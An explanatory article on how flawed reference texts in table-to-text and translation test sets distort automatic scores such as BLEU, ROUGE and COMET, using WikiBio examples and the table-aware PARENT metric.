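# Flawed reference texts in table-to-text and translation test sets

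## What a reference text is and how it can mislead a score

A reference text, or reference, is a model answer that a person has written for one item in a test set. Developers score a program that produces text by measuring how similar its output is to the reference. This is common in table-to-text generation and machine translation. In table-to-text generation, a system writes a sentence or paragraph describing a small table, such as one with a person's name, birth date and occupation. In machine translation, a system rewrites a text in another language with the same meaning.

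Many references in widely used test sets have faults. Some state facts that their table does not contain, some keep the word order and phrasing of the source language, and some are wrong. A score based on such a reference can rank a worse output above a better one, and developers who rely on the score may keep the worse version of their system.

Developers rely on automatic scores because human judgement is slow. In *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019) treat human ratings as the only gold standard for generated text, but one too expensive to repeat after every small change to a system. In *ROUGE*, Lin estimates that even a simple manual evaluation of summaries, at the scale of one research competition, would take more than 3,000 hours. Developers of translation systems want to know the effect of a change on the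 day they make it.

### BLEU and ROUGE

The older automatic scores count the n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words, that the output and the reference share. "The roof" is a bigram (n = 2), and a single word is a unigram. Precision is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference, so superfluous words lower it. Recall is the share of the reference's n-grams that also occur in the output, so omissions lower it.

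The best-known score of this kind, BLEU, dates from 2002 and builds on precision. Its inventors, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, first had to close a loophole. The nonsense output "the the the the the the the" has a unigram precision of 7/7 against the reference "The cat is on the mat", since every one of its words occurs there. BLEU therefore clips the counts: a word earns credit only as often as it occurs in a reference, which here is twice, and the precision falls to 2/7. For each n from 1 to 4, the program adds up the clipped matches over the whole test set and divides by the number of n-grams in the output. The result is four precisions, p₁ to p₄, which BLEU combines as a geometric mean and multiplies by a brevity penalty, BP:

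BLEU = BP × exp( ¼ · (log p₁ + log p₂ + log p₃ + log p₄) )

BP = 1 if c > r, otherwise exp(1 − r/c)

Here c is the total length of the output in words and r the total length of the references. The penalty is needed because a two-word output such as "of the" has perfect precision against any reference that contains the phrase. Recall would also penalize short outputs, but Papineni and colleagues wanted to use several references per sentence, and recall works badly with more than one. If one translator writes "I always do" and another "I invariably do", an output that reproduces both adverbs has higher recall than one that picks either, but is a worse translation.

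BLEU runs from 0 to 1, and few translations reach 1 unless they are identical to a reference. On a test of about 500 sentences, a human translator scored 0.2571 against two references and 0.3468 against four, because the larger set contained more of the wordings a competent translator might choose. A valid translation can therefore lose points even when the reference is faultless. Papineni and colleagues give the example of a system that writes "East Asian economy" where every reference has "economy of East Asia". They argue that such losses cancel out, because they affect all systems alike and because the references come from translators with different styles. When they used only one of four references, picked at random for each of 40 news stories, their five systems kept the same order. They concluded that a single reference may be enough if the test set is large and the references do not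 all come from one translator.

That argument assumes that mismatches affect systems more or less at random. If a fault in the references resembles the typical output of some systems more than others, it favors the same systems in sentence after sentence.

Lin designed ROUGE for summaries. ROUGE-N measures n-gram recall, which is the number of matching n-grams divided by the number of n-grams in the references, whereas BLEU divides by the number in the output. A variant, ROUGE-L, uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, gaps allowed. Take the reference "police killed the gunman" and the outputs "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". Each output shares one bigram with the reference, so ROUGE-2 gives them the same score although they mean opposite things. ROUGE-L gives the first 3/4 and the second 2/4. By 2019, automatic evaluation of table-to-text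 generation relied largely on BLEU and ROUGE.

### Learned and reference-free metrics

Counting matching words gives no credit for a synonym. Learned metrics are meant to compare meaning instead. *COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) uses a multilingual language model to convert the source sentence, the output and the reference each into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the sentence's content. It multiplies the output's vector element by element with each of the other two, and also takes the absolute differences. A small neural network receives these results along with the output and reference vectors. The network is trained on translations that people have rated, and it predicts the rating a person would give a new one.

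COMET allows for different wording, but it is still a reference-based metric. Rei and colleagues left the plain vector of the source out of the network's input because, in a trial, it improved agreement with human ratings in only 8 of 18 language pairs, by an average of 0.0009. They reasoned that the most important information comes from the reference, which is a reasonable assumption when the reference is good.

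A reference-free metric computes its score from the input and the output alone. In translation this is usually called quality estimation, or QE. Some QE metrics, such as CometKiwi and MetricX-24, are models trained to score translations without a reference. A newer approach is to ask a large language model for a score. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, entered a system of this type in the 2026 competition of WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation. In the competition, teams translate a common test set and others submit metrics to score the results. Their prompt asks GPT-5.4 to rate each segment without listing errors or giving reasons.

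A metric that uses no reference avoids a reference's faults but has faults of its own. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) had to build substitute references for WMT's 2026 test, in which ten language pairs had no human reference. Seven models translated 3,277 documents, and two QE metrics together chose the best version of each. A language identifier then flagged 154 of the chosen translations as written in the wrong language. Nine of those were false alarms over Indonesian, but most of the rest were fluent Russian or Ukrainian where the task called for Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian. Even simply counting the words shared with a Kazakh reference would have exposed a Russian text. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) also warned that automatic rankings may favour systems that use a QE metric to pick their final output from several candidates,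 and said that the official ranking would be based on human evaluation.

Language models have not made references unnecessary. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025), large language models did well at scoring whole systems, but older reference-based metrics beat them at scoring single segments.

### Checking a metric against human ratings

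To find out whether a metric is any good, researchers compare its scores with human ratings of the same outputs. Pearson's correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and reaches 1 when the two sets of numbers lie on one rising straight line. Kendall's tau uses only the order. It takes every pair of items, counts the pairs that the metric and the human raters put in the same order (concordant) and the pairs they put in opposite order (discordant), and computes

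tau = (concordant − discordant) / (concordant + discordant)

If people rank four systems A, B, C, D and the metric ranks them A, C, B, D, the two rankings agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

Both measures apply at two levels. A system-level correlation compares each system's average score with its average human rating. A segment-level correlation compares scores with human ratings for single sentences or paragraphs. A high correlation is much harder to achieve at the segment level, because errors on individual sentences no longer average out. The segment level also matters when choosing between two translations of the same sentence.

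High system-level correlations deserve some suspicion. Papineni and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.99 between BLEU and a group of English-speaking judges, and 0.96 for a group of native Chinese speakers. Those figures rest on five "systems", two of which were human translators far ahead of the machines. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020) point out in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* that when systems differ that much, any metric that can tell the best from the worst will correlate well. Metrics can do much worse when all the translations are good. Kanojia and colleagues found that three QE metrics agreed closely with one another across all candidates, with Pearson correlations of 0.79 to 0.87, mainly because all three could separate usable translations from broken ones. But on the translations that people had rated best, drawn from 1,409 paragraphs of the 2025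 test, the correlation with human scores was 0.495 for MetricX-24, 0.166 for xCOMET and 0.071 for CometKiwi. A narrow range of quality lowers any correlation, but 0.071 is close to zero.

On the 2019 English–German data, Rei and colleagues measured a segment-level tau of 0.248 for BLEU and 0.427 for the best version of COMET. This means that BLEU gave the better of two translations the higher score in about 62 pairs out of 100, and COMET did so in about 71, compared with 50 for guessing. These were the easier pairs, because the organisers had dropped those whose human ratings were within 25 points of each other on a 100-point scale.

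All of this assumes that the human ratings are sound, but their quality varies a great deal. The most careful common protocol is MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), in which raters mark each error instead of giving an overall impression. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) set up a version for translation that has become a model for later work. Professional translators see the whole document and highlight up to five errors per segment. They give each error a category (accuracy, fluency, terminology, style or local conventions) and a severity. A major error adds 5 points, a minor one 1 point, and a minor punctuation error 0.1. A segment too garbled to analyse gets 25. The segment's score is the average over its raters, a system's score is the average over its segments, and lower is better.

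The choice of protocol can reverse a result. In WMT's own 2020 evaluation for Chinese–English, crowd workers ranked one of the human translations last of nine entries. Under MQM, it ranked second of ten, behind only the other human translation. The crowd workers had rated outputs against a reference, not the Chinese source, so a reference can also distort human judgement. WMT has since moved to error span annotation (ESA), a simpler protocol related to MQM in which raters mark the errors and then score the segment from 0 to 100.

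### Errors and machine text in the reference

The simplest flaw in a reference is a mistake, such as a mistranslated word. A system that gets the word right then loses matches, and a system that makes the same mistake gains them. Such errors are not rare even in professional work. Freitag and colleagues' 2021 study applied MQM to two human references for Chinese–English, and the better one averaged 3.43 penalty points per segment. About 2.7 of those points came from major errors, which at 5 points each is roughly one major error in every two segments.

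An error-free reference can also mislead a score if it was post-edited, meaning that someone corrected an existing translation, often a machine's, instead of translating from scratch. Post-editing is faster and can produce a good translation, but the result tends to keep much of the machine's vocabulary and sentence structure. As a reference, it is then closer to the output of the system that wrote the draft, and of similar systems, than an independent translation would be. Users can allow for this if they know about it, but not if a translator uses a machine draft without declaring it. To prevent this, Freitag and colleagues in 2020 barred their translators from using machine translation, dictionaries and translation memories, and the translation agency installed a tool that blocked copying the source text and pasting anything into the translation. The test data format for WMT26 (2026) instead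 labels each reference as translated by people, post-edited by people or selected by a program.

### Translationese

Translationese is the set of traits that mark a text as translated. Researchers trace the term to Gellerstam's *Translationese in Swedish novels translated from English* (1986). *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann, 2026) repeats his classic example. English often combines an adjective with an empty noun, as in "a silly thing happened". A translator can translate this word for word as *en fånig sak hände*, but a Swede writing freely would more likely put *något fånigt hände*, "something silly happened".

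Interference is the general name for such traces of the source language, whether in word choice, word order or sentence structure. A common form is monotonic translation, which keeps phrases in the source order even where the target language normally uses a different order. Another component is simplification, in which the translated text uses a smaller vocabulary or plainer constructions than the original, or loses part of its message.

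None of this makes a translation bad. *En fånig sak hände* conveys the meaning, but the construction is more common in translated Swedish than in original Swedish. In Tirkkonen-Condit's *Translationese*, people could not readily tell translated texts from original ones. Classifiers separate the two easily, according to earlier research that Kunz and colleagues summarise. The most likely explanation is that translationese shows more in frequencies across a body of text, such as a test set, than in any single sentence.

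Machine translation is also prone to translationese, so a literal output resembles a literal reference. An invented example shows the effect on bigram precision. The German source sentence is *Für die Reparatur des Daches fehlt der Gemeinde das Geld*. A translator who stays close to the German writes the reference "For the repair of the roof the town lacks the money." Another might have written "The town does not have the money to repair the roof." The table shows the outputs of two systems.

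| Output | Bigram precision with the literal reference | Bigram precision with the natural reference |
|---|---|---|
| For the repair of the roof the municipality lacks the money. | 8/10 = 0.80 | 2/10 = 0.20 |
| The town cannot afford to repair the roof. | 2/7 = 0.29 | 4/7 = 0.57 |

With the literal reference, the stiff output scores much higher than the natural one. The natural output shares only "the town" and "the roof" with that reference, and a full BLEU calculation on this one sentence would also multiply its score by a brevity penalty of 0.69, because it has eight words and the reference has eleven. With the natural reference, the natural output scores higher, although neither output has changed.

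The natural reference is also imperfect. It gives the good output only 0.57, because "cannot afford to" is a valid wording that the translator happened not to choose. Any single reference can lower scores this way, as happened with "East Asian economy", but over a large test set the loss falls more or less evenly on good systems. The literal reference favours whichever system stays closest to the source, so a larger test set only makes the wrong ranking look more certain. Better metrics do not remove the problem by themselves. Freitag and colleagues found in 2020 that paraphrased references improved agreement with human ratings even for metrics that compare vectors instead of words.

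### Divergence from the input

In table-to-text generation, the typical flaw is in the content. Dhingra and colleagues call a reference divergent when it mentions information that nobody could get from the table, or leaves out useful information that the table contains. When a system adds unsupported information, researchers often call it hallucination. Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation*, count an output as unfaithful if any part of it lacks support in the input. They distinguish intrinsic errors, which contradict the input, from extrinsic errors, which the input neither supports nor contradicts. In one of their examples, a table contains a man's name, birth date and birthplace and the caption "FBI surveillance photo", and a system described him as a criminal defense attorney.

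A statement that the source does not support can still be true. Li and colleagues cite work on summaries in which much of the material that went beyond the source was correct according to world knowledge. In a test reference, though, it hardly matters whether an unsupported statement about a person is true, because a system that has only the table cannot derive it and will usually be wrong if it guesses.

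A faithful output loses recall because it cannot match the reference's extra words, and it also loses precision if it reports a fact from the table that the reference omits. An output that invents a detail of the same type as the reference's extra one, such as the wrong employer in the right phrase, still gets credit for matching the words around it.

Divergence is common in datasets that developers build by automatically pairing tables with existing texts. The people who wrote those texts were not describing the tables and had no reason to include only facts from them. In WikiBio, a dataset of Wikipedia biographies, Dhingra and colleagues found that 62% of the references contained information missing from the table.

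## WikiBio biographies that say more than their tables

Lebret, Grangier and Auli (2016), in *Neural Text Generation from Structured Data with Application to the Biography Domain*, introduced WikiBio to train and test a neural network that writes the first sentence of a biography. Earlier datasets for the task held at most a few tens of thousands of records and used only about 350 different words each. WikiBio contains all 728,321 English Wikipedia biographies that had an infobox in September 2015. An infobox is a panel that lists facts such as the person's name, birth date and occupation. A program paired each infobox with the first sentence of its article, which became the reference. Lebret and colleagues used 80% of the pairs for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing.

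Wikipedia's editors write the infobox and the opening sentence for a reader who sees both, so neither has to repeat the other. The opening sentence usually explains why someone is notable, and the infobox often has no field for that. On average the sentence has 26.1 tokens (words and punctuation marks), of which 9.5 also occur in the infobox. Some of the rest are words such as "was" and "the", which add no facts, but that still leaves many tokens that could state facts missing from the infobox.

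Lebret and colleagues' own example, the scientist Frederick Parker-Rhodes, has this problem. The first sentence of his article lists six occupations, from linguist to mycologist, but his infobox does not directly state any of them. The birth month also differs, March in the sentence and November in the infobox, probably because an editor changed one and forgot the other. A system that copies the infobox date correctly therefore loses matches with the reference. With no occupation directly stated in the infobox, one version of their network described Parker-Rhodes as an Australian rules footballer who had played for Carlton. In their conclusion, they called for a way to measure factual accuracy beyond BLEU and ROUGE.

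The same pairs also serve as training data, so a system can learn to add facts that are not in its table. *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation* (2021) treats WikiBio's mismatches mainly as a training problem.

### Three descriptions of Michael Dahlquist

Dhingra and colleagues illustrate the effect on scores with one WikiBio entry. Michael Dahlquist's infobox lists his name, his birth on December 22, 1965 in Seattle, Washington, his death on July 14, 2005 in Skokie, Illinois, the occupation "Drummer" and the instrument "Drums". The reference contains his name and dates, followed by "was a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm", but the infobox doesn't mention Silkworm.

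They wrote three possible outputs, each beginning with the correct name and dates, followed by "was a drummer". The BLEU and ROUGE scores in the table are theirs. The fractions, which follow from the BLEU formula, show how many of each output's n-grams occur in the reference.

| Output after "was a drummer" | 1-grams | 2-grams | 3-grams | 4-grams | Brevity penalty | BLEU | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
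| in the California band Grateful Dead. | 20/23 | 17/22 | 16/21 | 15/20 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| (ends here) | 17/17 | 15/16 | 14/15 | 13/14 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| from Seattle, Washington. | 18/21 | 15/20 | 14/19 | 13/18 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

The Grateful Dead output is clearly the worst, since it puts Dahlquist in a band he did not belong to, but it has the highest BLEU score. It matches the reference on "in the" and "band", the words around the invented name, and it is long enough to avoid the brevity penalty. The output that stops at "drummer" has much higher precision at every n and would score 0.95 without the penalty. But it is five words shorter than the reference because it omits "in the Seattle band Silkworm". The brevity penalty lowers its score by a quarter for this omission, even though the table doesn't mention the band.

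Dhingra and colleagues consider the Seattle output the best, because it is correct and reports more of the table. It gets credit for "Seattle", but "from", "Washington" and the extra comma match nothing in the reference.

The ROUGE figures agree with a later form of the metric, which combines precision and recall by dividing twice the number of matching 4-grams by the total number of 4-grams in the output and the reference. The short output scores 2 × 13/(14 + 19), or 0.79. The Seattle output has the same 13 matches but four more 4-grams, so it scores 2 × 13/(18 + 19), or 0.70. By this measure, the output that adds a correct fact from the table scores lower than the one that invents a band.

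Dhingra and colleagues computed BLEU for single sentences here only as an illustration. They needed human judgements to find out whether the problem persists over many tables.

### What people preferred

They built 16 systems, one that filled in a template and 15 neural networks, and sampled 1,100 tables from WikiBio's tuning data. The strongest kind, the pointer-generator network, can either choose each word from its vocabulary or copy it from the table. The neural systems were small recurrent networks from 2019, far weaker than current language models.

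About 500 crowd workers saw a table with a pair of sentences, either two outputs or an output and the reference, and chose the better description. With eight pairs per table, this gave 8,800 judgements. The instructions named three criteria:

- naturalness: which sentence sounds more like the work of a native speaker
- faithfulness: which sentence contains only information that is also in the table
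- informativeness: which sentence captures the most important information in the table

Only one worker judged each pair, so a single judgement may be unreliable, but the averages for whole systems varied little. Dhingra and colleagues converted the choices into one score per system with Thurstone's method, which places systems on a scale by how often people preferred each to the others. Only the differences between scores are meaningful.

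The pointer-generator network scored 0.40 and the references 0.20. The other systems scored below zero, from −0.12 for a simpler network to −0.28 for the simplest, with the template at −0.19. People therefore preferred the best system's sentences to the references, which BLEU and ROUGE treat as ideal. This is partly because workers were instructed to count any additional information against a sentence, even if it was true. Someone who wanted to know who Michael Dahlquist was would probably choose the sentence about Silkworm, but the instruction sets the right standard for a system that has to describe a table.

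In a separate task, three workers judged whether the table supported everything in each reference, and the majority decided. Only 38% of the references passed, which gives the figure of 62% with unsupported content. The workers often disagreed. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.30. If individual workers said yes about as often as the majority did, two of them agreed on roughly 67 references in 100, compared with 53 by chance. Much depends on what counts as a reasonable inference, such as whether someone born in Seattle is "from Seattle". The 38% is best read as a rough estimate.

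### How the metrics agreed with people

Dhingra and colleagues then calculated the system-level Pearson correlation between each metric and the human scores for two groups of systems. The first group had four very different systems: the template and one network of each kind. The second had 13 versions of the pointer-generator network, most of which differed in beam size (the number of partial sentences the system keeps as it writes) and in how strongly they favoured longer sentences. All 13 wrote fluently and differed mainly in how much information they gave and how accurate it was. METEOR and CIDEr are two more metrics that compare an output only with the reference.

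| Metric | Four kinds of system | 13 settings of one system |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.548 | 0.407 |
| ROUGE | 0.518 | −0.585 |
| METEOR | 0.697 | −0.079 |
| CIDEr | 0.674 | −0.516 |

The correlations of about 0.5 in the first column are poor for systems that differ so much in quality, though the exact values mean little with only four systems. The second column is closer to what developers do from day to day. Its figures are less certain, with a margin of about 0.15 for BLEU and ROUGE, but the negative value for ROUGE is well outside that margin.

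A developer who tried all 13 settings and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score would do worse than by choosing at random, because the correlation of −0.585 means that settings with higher ROUGE scores tended to be the ones people liked less. The developer would see the score rise and have no sign that the descriptions were getting worse. Tuning this way is normal practice. Lebret and colleagues chose their network's settings by maximizing BLEU on 1,000 sentences, and stopped training when BLEU stopped improving.

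BLEU's correlation of 0.407 is at least positive, but it accounts for only about a sixth of the variation in human scores. On single pairs of outputs, BLEU agreed with the workers' choice only 55.6% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

### Supported references that leave things out

Dhingra and colleagues tested whether it would help to drop the references with unsupported content and score systems on the rest. They drew subsets of the 1,100 tables with different shares of supported references and recalculated the correlations. For the 13 settings of one system, BLEU's correlation was lowest when every reference was supported.

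WikiBio references that the table fully supports tend to leave out much of it. A short sentence with a name, a birth date and a nationality is unlikely to contain anything unsupported, but it is a poor guide to what a good description could include. Systems that report more of the table than such a reference lose BLEU points, although the workers did not rate them lower for it.

One of the paper's sample outputs has a lower BLEU score because it includes a correct fact. The reference gives Vedran Nikšić's birth date and birthplace and describes him as a Croatian football striker. The pointer-generator network gave the birth date, called him a Croatian football forward and added "who is currently a free agent", which the table supports but the reference omits. The output scores 0.48 against this one reference and would score 0.62 without the added clause.

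Filtering therefore removes one kind of divergence but makes the other more common in the test set. Dhingra and colleagues propose a metric, PARENT, that also compares the output with the table.

### A cleaner test set

*SynthBio* (Yuan et al., 2021) audited WikiBio's references again and built a replacement for its test set. It used a version of WikiBio whose references are the article's opening paragraphs, averaging about 98 words, so its figures are not directly comparable with the 38%. Crowd workers rated 400 samples from each dataset. WikiBio's references mentioned 44% of the facts in the infobox. Their faithfulness averaged 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 4, where 2 means that less than half of the reference's information is in the infobox and 3 means that more than half is. Workers still judged 97% of the references fluent.

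For SynthBio, a large language model drafted infoboxes for invented people and then three biographies for each person. Human editors corrected the infoboxes and then the biographies, deleting whatever the infobox did not support and adding facts the draft had missed. They rejected 43% of the biographies as beyond repair and changed nearly all the others. The final set has 4,692 biographies of 2,249 people. The biographies cover 86% of the infobox facts and average 3.75 for faithfulness. Because these references are post-edited machine text, they may favour systems that write like the model that drafted them.

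Yuan and colleagues then trained Google's T5 language model on WikiBio and tested it on both WikiBio and SynthBio. The largest version had a ROUGE score of 41.9 on WikiBio and 20.4 on SynthBio. Human raters, who saw no references, found its SynthBio outputs more faithful, at 3.7 against 3.16. Yuan and colleagues conclude that poor references inflate the WikiBio scores. This is plausible, since a system trained on WikiBio learns to imitate its references, including their unsupported claims. But the outputs mentioned only about a third of the infobox facts on either set. SynthBio's references cover 86% of those facts, so they share less text with the outputs, and some of the drop in ROUGE probably reflects real omissions.

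SynthBio's people are fictional so that a model can't have memorized facts about them. This has become more important since 2019, when Dhingra and colleagues assumed that a system would hardly ever produce a word like "Silkworm" unless it was in the table. Yuan and colleagues later gave a large language model only a real person's name and three sample biographies, and it wrote accurate statements about the person, including some that were not in the infobox. If a model has memorized the Wikipedia article, it can raise its BLEU and ROUGE scores by matching the part of a WikiBio reference that the table doesn't support.

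Recent papers still list WikiBio as a dataset. *ADAM* (2025), which presents a newer collection of biographies, names it among existing datasets. Deng, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Structuring the Unstructured*, include it in a survey of benchmarks for the reverse task, building tables from text, and note that WikiBio's test set has not been manually checked. Researchers who care most about faithfulness have begun to use other data. Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *SCOPE*, cite the 2019 findings about BLEU and test their method for reducing unsupported content on four other datasets of tables and similar structured data. *FreshTab* (2025), a newer benchmark that takes its tables from Wikipedia, uses no reference texts in its main evaluation. Instead, crowd workers highlight the errors in a sample of outputs, and a trained model checks outputs against the table.

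## The PARENT metric, which also checks the table

Dhingra and colleagues proposed PARENT, short for Precision And Recall of Entailed N-grams from the Table. A table entails a phrase if a reader can reasonably infer the phrase from it. For precision, a phrase in the output counts as correct if it occurs in the reference or the table supports it, so a system isn't penalized for reporting a fact from the table that the reference left out. For recall, a phrase in the reference counts only as far as the table supports it, so a system isn't penalized for leaving out unsupported details such as Silkworm.

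### How far the table supports a phrase

PARENT gives every n-gram g a weight w(g) between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that g is correct given the table. Dhingra and colleagues tested two ways of estimating it. The word-overlap model looks for each of the n words of g anywhere in the table, whether in a value or in a label such as "birth place":

w(g) = (number of words of g that occur in the table) / n

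In Michael Dahlquist's infobox, "Seattle, Washington" gets a weight of 1, because the program counts the comma as a word and all three words appear in the infobox. "Drummer from Seattle" gets 2/3, and "Grateful Dead" gets 0.

The co-occurrence model learns from the training pairs how often a word x appears in the text when a word v appears in the table. From these counts it estimates Pr(x ⇐ v), the probability that v supports x. For each word of g it picks the table word that supports it best, and then takes the geometric mean:

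Pr(gⱼ) = the highest Pr(gⱼ ⇐ v) over all words v in the table

w(g) = (Pr(g₁) × Pr(g₂) × … × Pr(gₙ))^(1/n)

A plain product would give long phrases low weights just because they are long. This model can give credit for "French" where the table has "France", but it can also give credit wrongly. If biographies of people with "drums" in their infobox usually have "band" in the first sentence, then "band" gains weight even for a drummer whose infobox mentions no band.

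### Precision and recall

Let c(g) be the number of times g occurs in the output, and m(g) the number of those occurrences that match the reference, clipped as in BLEU. The entailed precision for n-grams of length n is

Pₙ = Σ [ m(g) + (c(g) − m(g)) × w(g) ] / Σ c(g)

Every n-gram that matches the reference scores 1, and every other n-gram scores its weight. The overall precision P is the geometric mean of P₁ to P₄, as in BLEU, but without a brevity penalty.

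Recall has two parts. Recall against the reference checks that the output is a proper sentence of the expected kind. With r(g) as the number of times g occurs in the reference, it is

RefRecallₙ = Σ m(g) × w(g) / Σ r(g) × w(g)

The sums run over the n-grams of the reference. "Silkworm" has a weight of 0, so it adds nothing to either sum, and omitting it doesn't lower an output's score. RefRecall is again the geometric mean over the four n-gram lengths.

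Recall against the table measures how much of the table the output reports. For each of the table's K records, PARENT finds the longest common subsequence (LCS) of the record's value vₖ and the output G, as ROUGE-L does, and divides its length by the number of words in the value:

TableRecall = (1/K) × Σ LCS(vₖ, G) / |vₖ|

A parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets how much each part counts:

Recall = RefRecall^(1−λ) × TableRecall^λ

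Because this is a geometric mean, an output must do well on both parts to get a high score. Dhingra and colleagues chose it to keep scores low for systems that copy values from the table without putting them into sentences. Developers can tune λ to human ratings if they have them. Otherwise, they set 1 − λ to the reference's recall against the table, so the table counts for more when the reference covers little of it. On WikiBio, this rule gives an average λ of 0.6.

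Finally, PARENT combines precision and recall:

PARENT = 2 × P × Recall / (P + Recall)

A system's score is its average over the test set. If a table has several references, PARENT uses the one that gives the highest score. It replaces any zero component with 0.00001, since a single zero would make the geometric mean zero.

### The three Dahlquist outputs again

In the Grateful Dead output, 20 of the 23 words and punctuation marks match the reference. The other three, "California", "Grateful" and "Dead", do not occur in the infobox, so they get no credit. P₁ is therefore 20/23, or 0.87, the same as BLEU's unigram precision.

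The Seattle output has 21 words and punctuation marks, of which 18 match the reference. The other three are "from", "Washington" and a comma. BLEU scores all three 0, for a precision of 18/21, or 0.86, slightly below that of the Grateful Dead output. PARENT also scores "from" 0, but it scores "Washington" and the comma 1 each because they appear in the infobox. This raises P₁ to 20/21, or 0.95.

The last column of the table shows the scores that Dhingra and colleagues published. The other columns come from the formulas, using the word-overlap model, λ = 0.5 and the infobox dates in the same word order as the sentence. These settings reproduce all three published scores.

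| Output after "was a drummer" | P | RefRecall | TableRecall | PARENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in the California band Grateful Dead. | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| (ends here) | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| from Seattle, Washington. | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

The ranking now matches a careful reader's. The Grateful Dead output drops to last because its invented words lower its precision and no brevity penalty lowers the scores of the shorter outputs. It still has the highest recall against the reference because "drummer in the" matches.

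The Seattle output scores higher than the short one only because of table recall. With λ = 0, which switches table recall off, the short output would score 0.91 and the Seattle output 0.90.

Table recall is a crude measure. No output mentions Skokie, but each gets a third of the credit for "Skokie, Illinois" because it contains a comma. None gets credit for the instrument, "Drums", because they all use "drummer" instead.

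### How well PARENT agreed with people

Dhingra and colleagues calculated correlations for the same two groups of systems as before. PARENT-W uses the word-overlap model and PARENT-C the co-occurrence model. BLEU-T is ordinary BLEU with the table's values as additional references. RG-F uses a neural network to rebuild the infobox from the output, then compares the result with the real infobox.

| Metric | Four kinds of system | 13 settings of one system | Average |
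|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.518 | −0.585 | −0.034 |
| BLEU | 0.548 | 0.407 | 0.478 |
| BLEU-T | 0.688 | 0.587 | 0.638 |
| RG-F | 0.753 | 0.763 | 0.758 |
| PARENT-C | 0.776 | 0.755 | 0.766 |
| PARENT-W | 0.912 | 0.763 | 0.838 |

All four metrics that use the table do better than BLEU. On the 13 settings, PARENT and RG-F are level, and the margin of about 0.12 is wide. RG-F does well there even though its network rebuilds infoboxes with an F-score of only 35%. PARENT-W needs no such network or any other training, so it is easier to apply to a new dataset. Its clear lead on the four kinds of system is based on only four data points.

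Tuning λ to the human ratings raised PARENT-W's average to 0.913. That figure is optimistic, since the tuning used the same ratings as the test.

Dhingra and colleagues tested PARENT-W by removing one component at a time. Without the weights w(g), its average correlation fell from 0.838 to 0.168, and without table recall it fell to 0.328. Both are lower than BLEU's 0.478, so the F-score and the n-gram matching do not explain PARENT-W's gain over BLEU. PARENT also stayed stable as the share of references fully supported by the table changed, but BLEU did not.

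PARENT has less to correct when the references are good. In the WebNLG challenge, a competition whose test items are small sets of facts such as "John E Blaha, birthPlace, San Antonio", people wrote the references directly from the facts. On 223 items and nine systems, PARENT-C had an average correlation of 0.846 with ratings of grammar, fluency and meaning, against 0.815 for BLEU. PARENT-C correlated better with the meaning ratings (0.877 against 0.775), while BLEU was slightly ahead on grammar and fluency. The co-occurrence model did better than word overlap here, probably because WebNLG's writers paraphrase more.

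PARENT is weak at comparing single pairs of sentences. PARENT-C agreed with the workers' choice 60.6% of the time and PARENT-W 59.8%, only four to five percentage points more than BLEU.

A later comparison on WikiBio was less favourable to PARENT. *Data-QuestEval* (Rebuffel, Scialom and colleagues, 2021) used human ratings of three systems' outputs for 200 tables. PARENT's correlation with the ratings of meaning was 0.095 and BLEU's was 0.081, neither significantly different from zero. PARENT is therefore useful for comparing whole systems, but much less useful for deciding which of two descriptions of the same person is better.

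### When a system knows what the table leaves out

PARENT's precision formula gives full credit to any n-gram that matches the reference, even if the table does not support it. Dhingra and colleagues accepted this because they assumed a system was unlikely to produce "Silkworm" without finding it in the table.

That was a fair assumption for rare names and for the systems of 2019, which had learned only from WikiBio, but it was already weaker for common words. A system that guesses "American" for a person whose infobox gives no nationality will often be right and get credit for the guess.

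If a language model that had memorized the article wrote "was a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm", its output would match the reference exactly. With the same settings as above, its PARENT score would be 0.87, higher than the 0.84 of the best supported output. Precision and recall against the reference would both be 1, and only the table recall of 0.58 would lower the score.

How often this happens is harder to establish. A model that is given a table and told to keep to it may behave differently from the one in Yuan and colleagues' test, which was given little more than a person's name. Axelsson and Skantze tested this with ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) in *Using Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Natural Language Generation from Knowledge Graphs* (2023). They drew 70 sets of seven facts about people from Wikidata, a public database. For each set they made a counterfactual version, with other real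 names, places and dates swapped in, and a fictional version with invented ones. They instructed the model not to add any other information.

ChatGPT added information anyway in 12 of the 70 factual texts, 10 of the counterfactual ones and 9 of the fictional ones. The differences are too small to be significant, and a model can't have memorized facts about invented people, so most of the additions probably don't come from memorized facts. Many are stock biographical phrases, such as a claim that the person "was survived by" a spouse or child. A few look more like background knowledge, such as the claim that Emperor Shun was the subject's predecessor.

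Models fine-tuned on facts and their descriptions also provide indirect evidence. *Investigating Pretrained Language Models for Graph-to-Text Generation* (2020) shuffled the input so that it no longer showed which name belonged to which property. For knowledge graphs, which are collections of facts like those in WebNLG, performance fell only slightly. The paper's explanation is that a model can match the names with sentences it saw in training.

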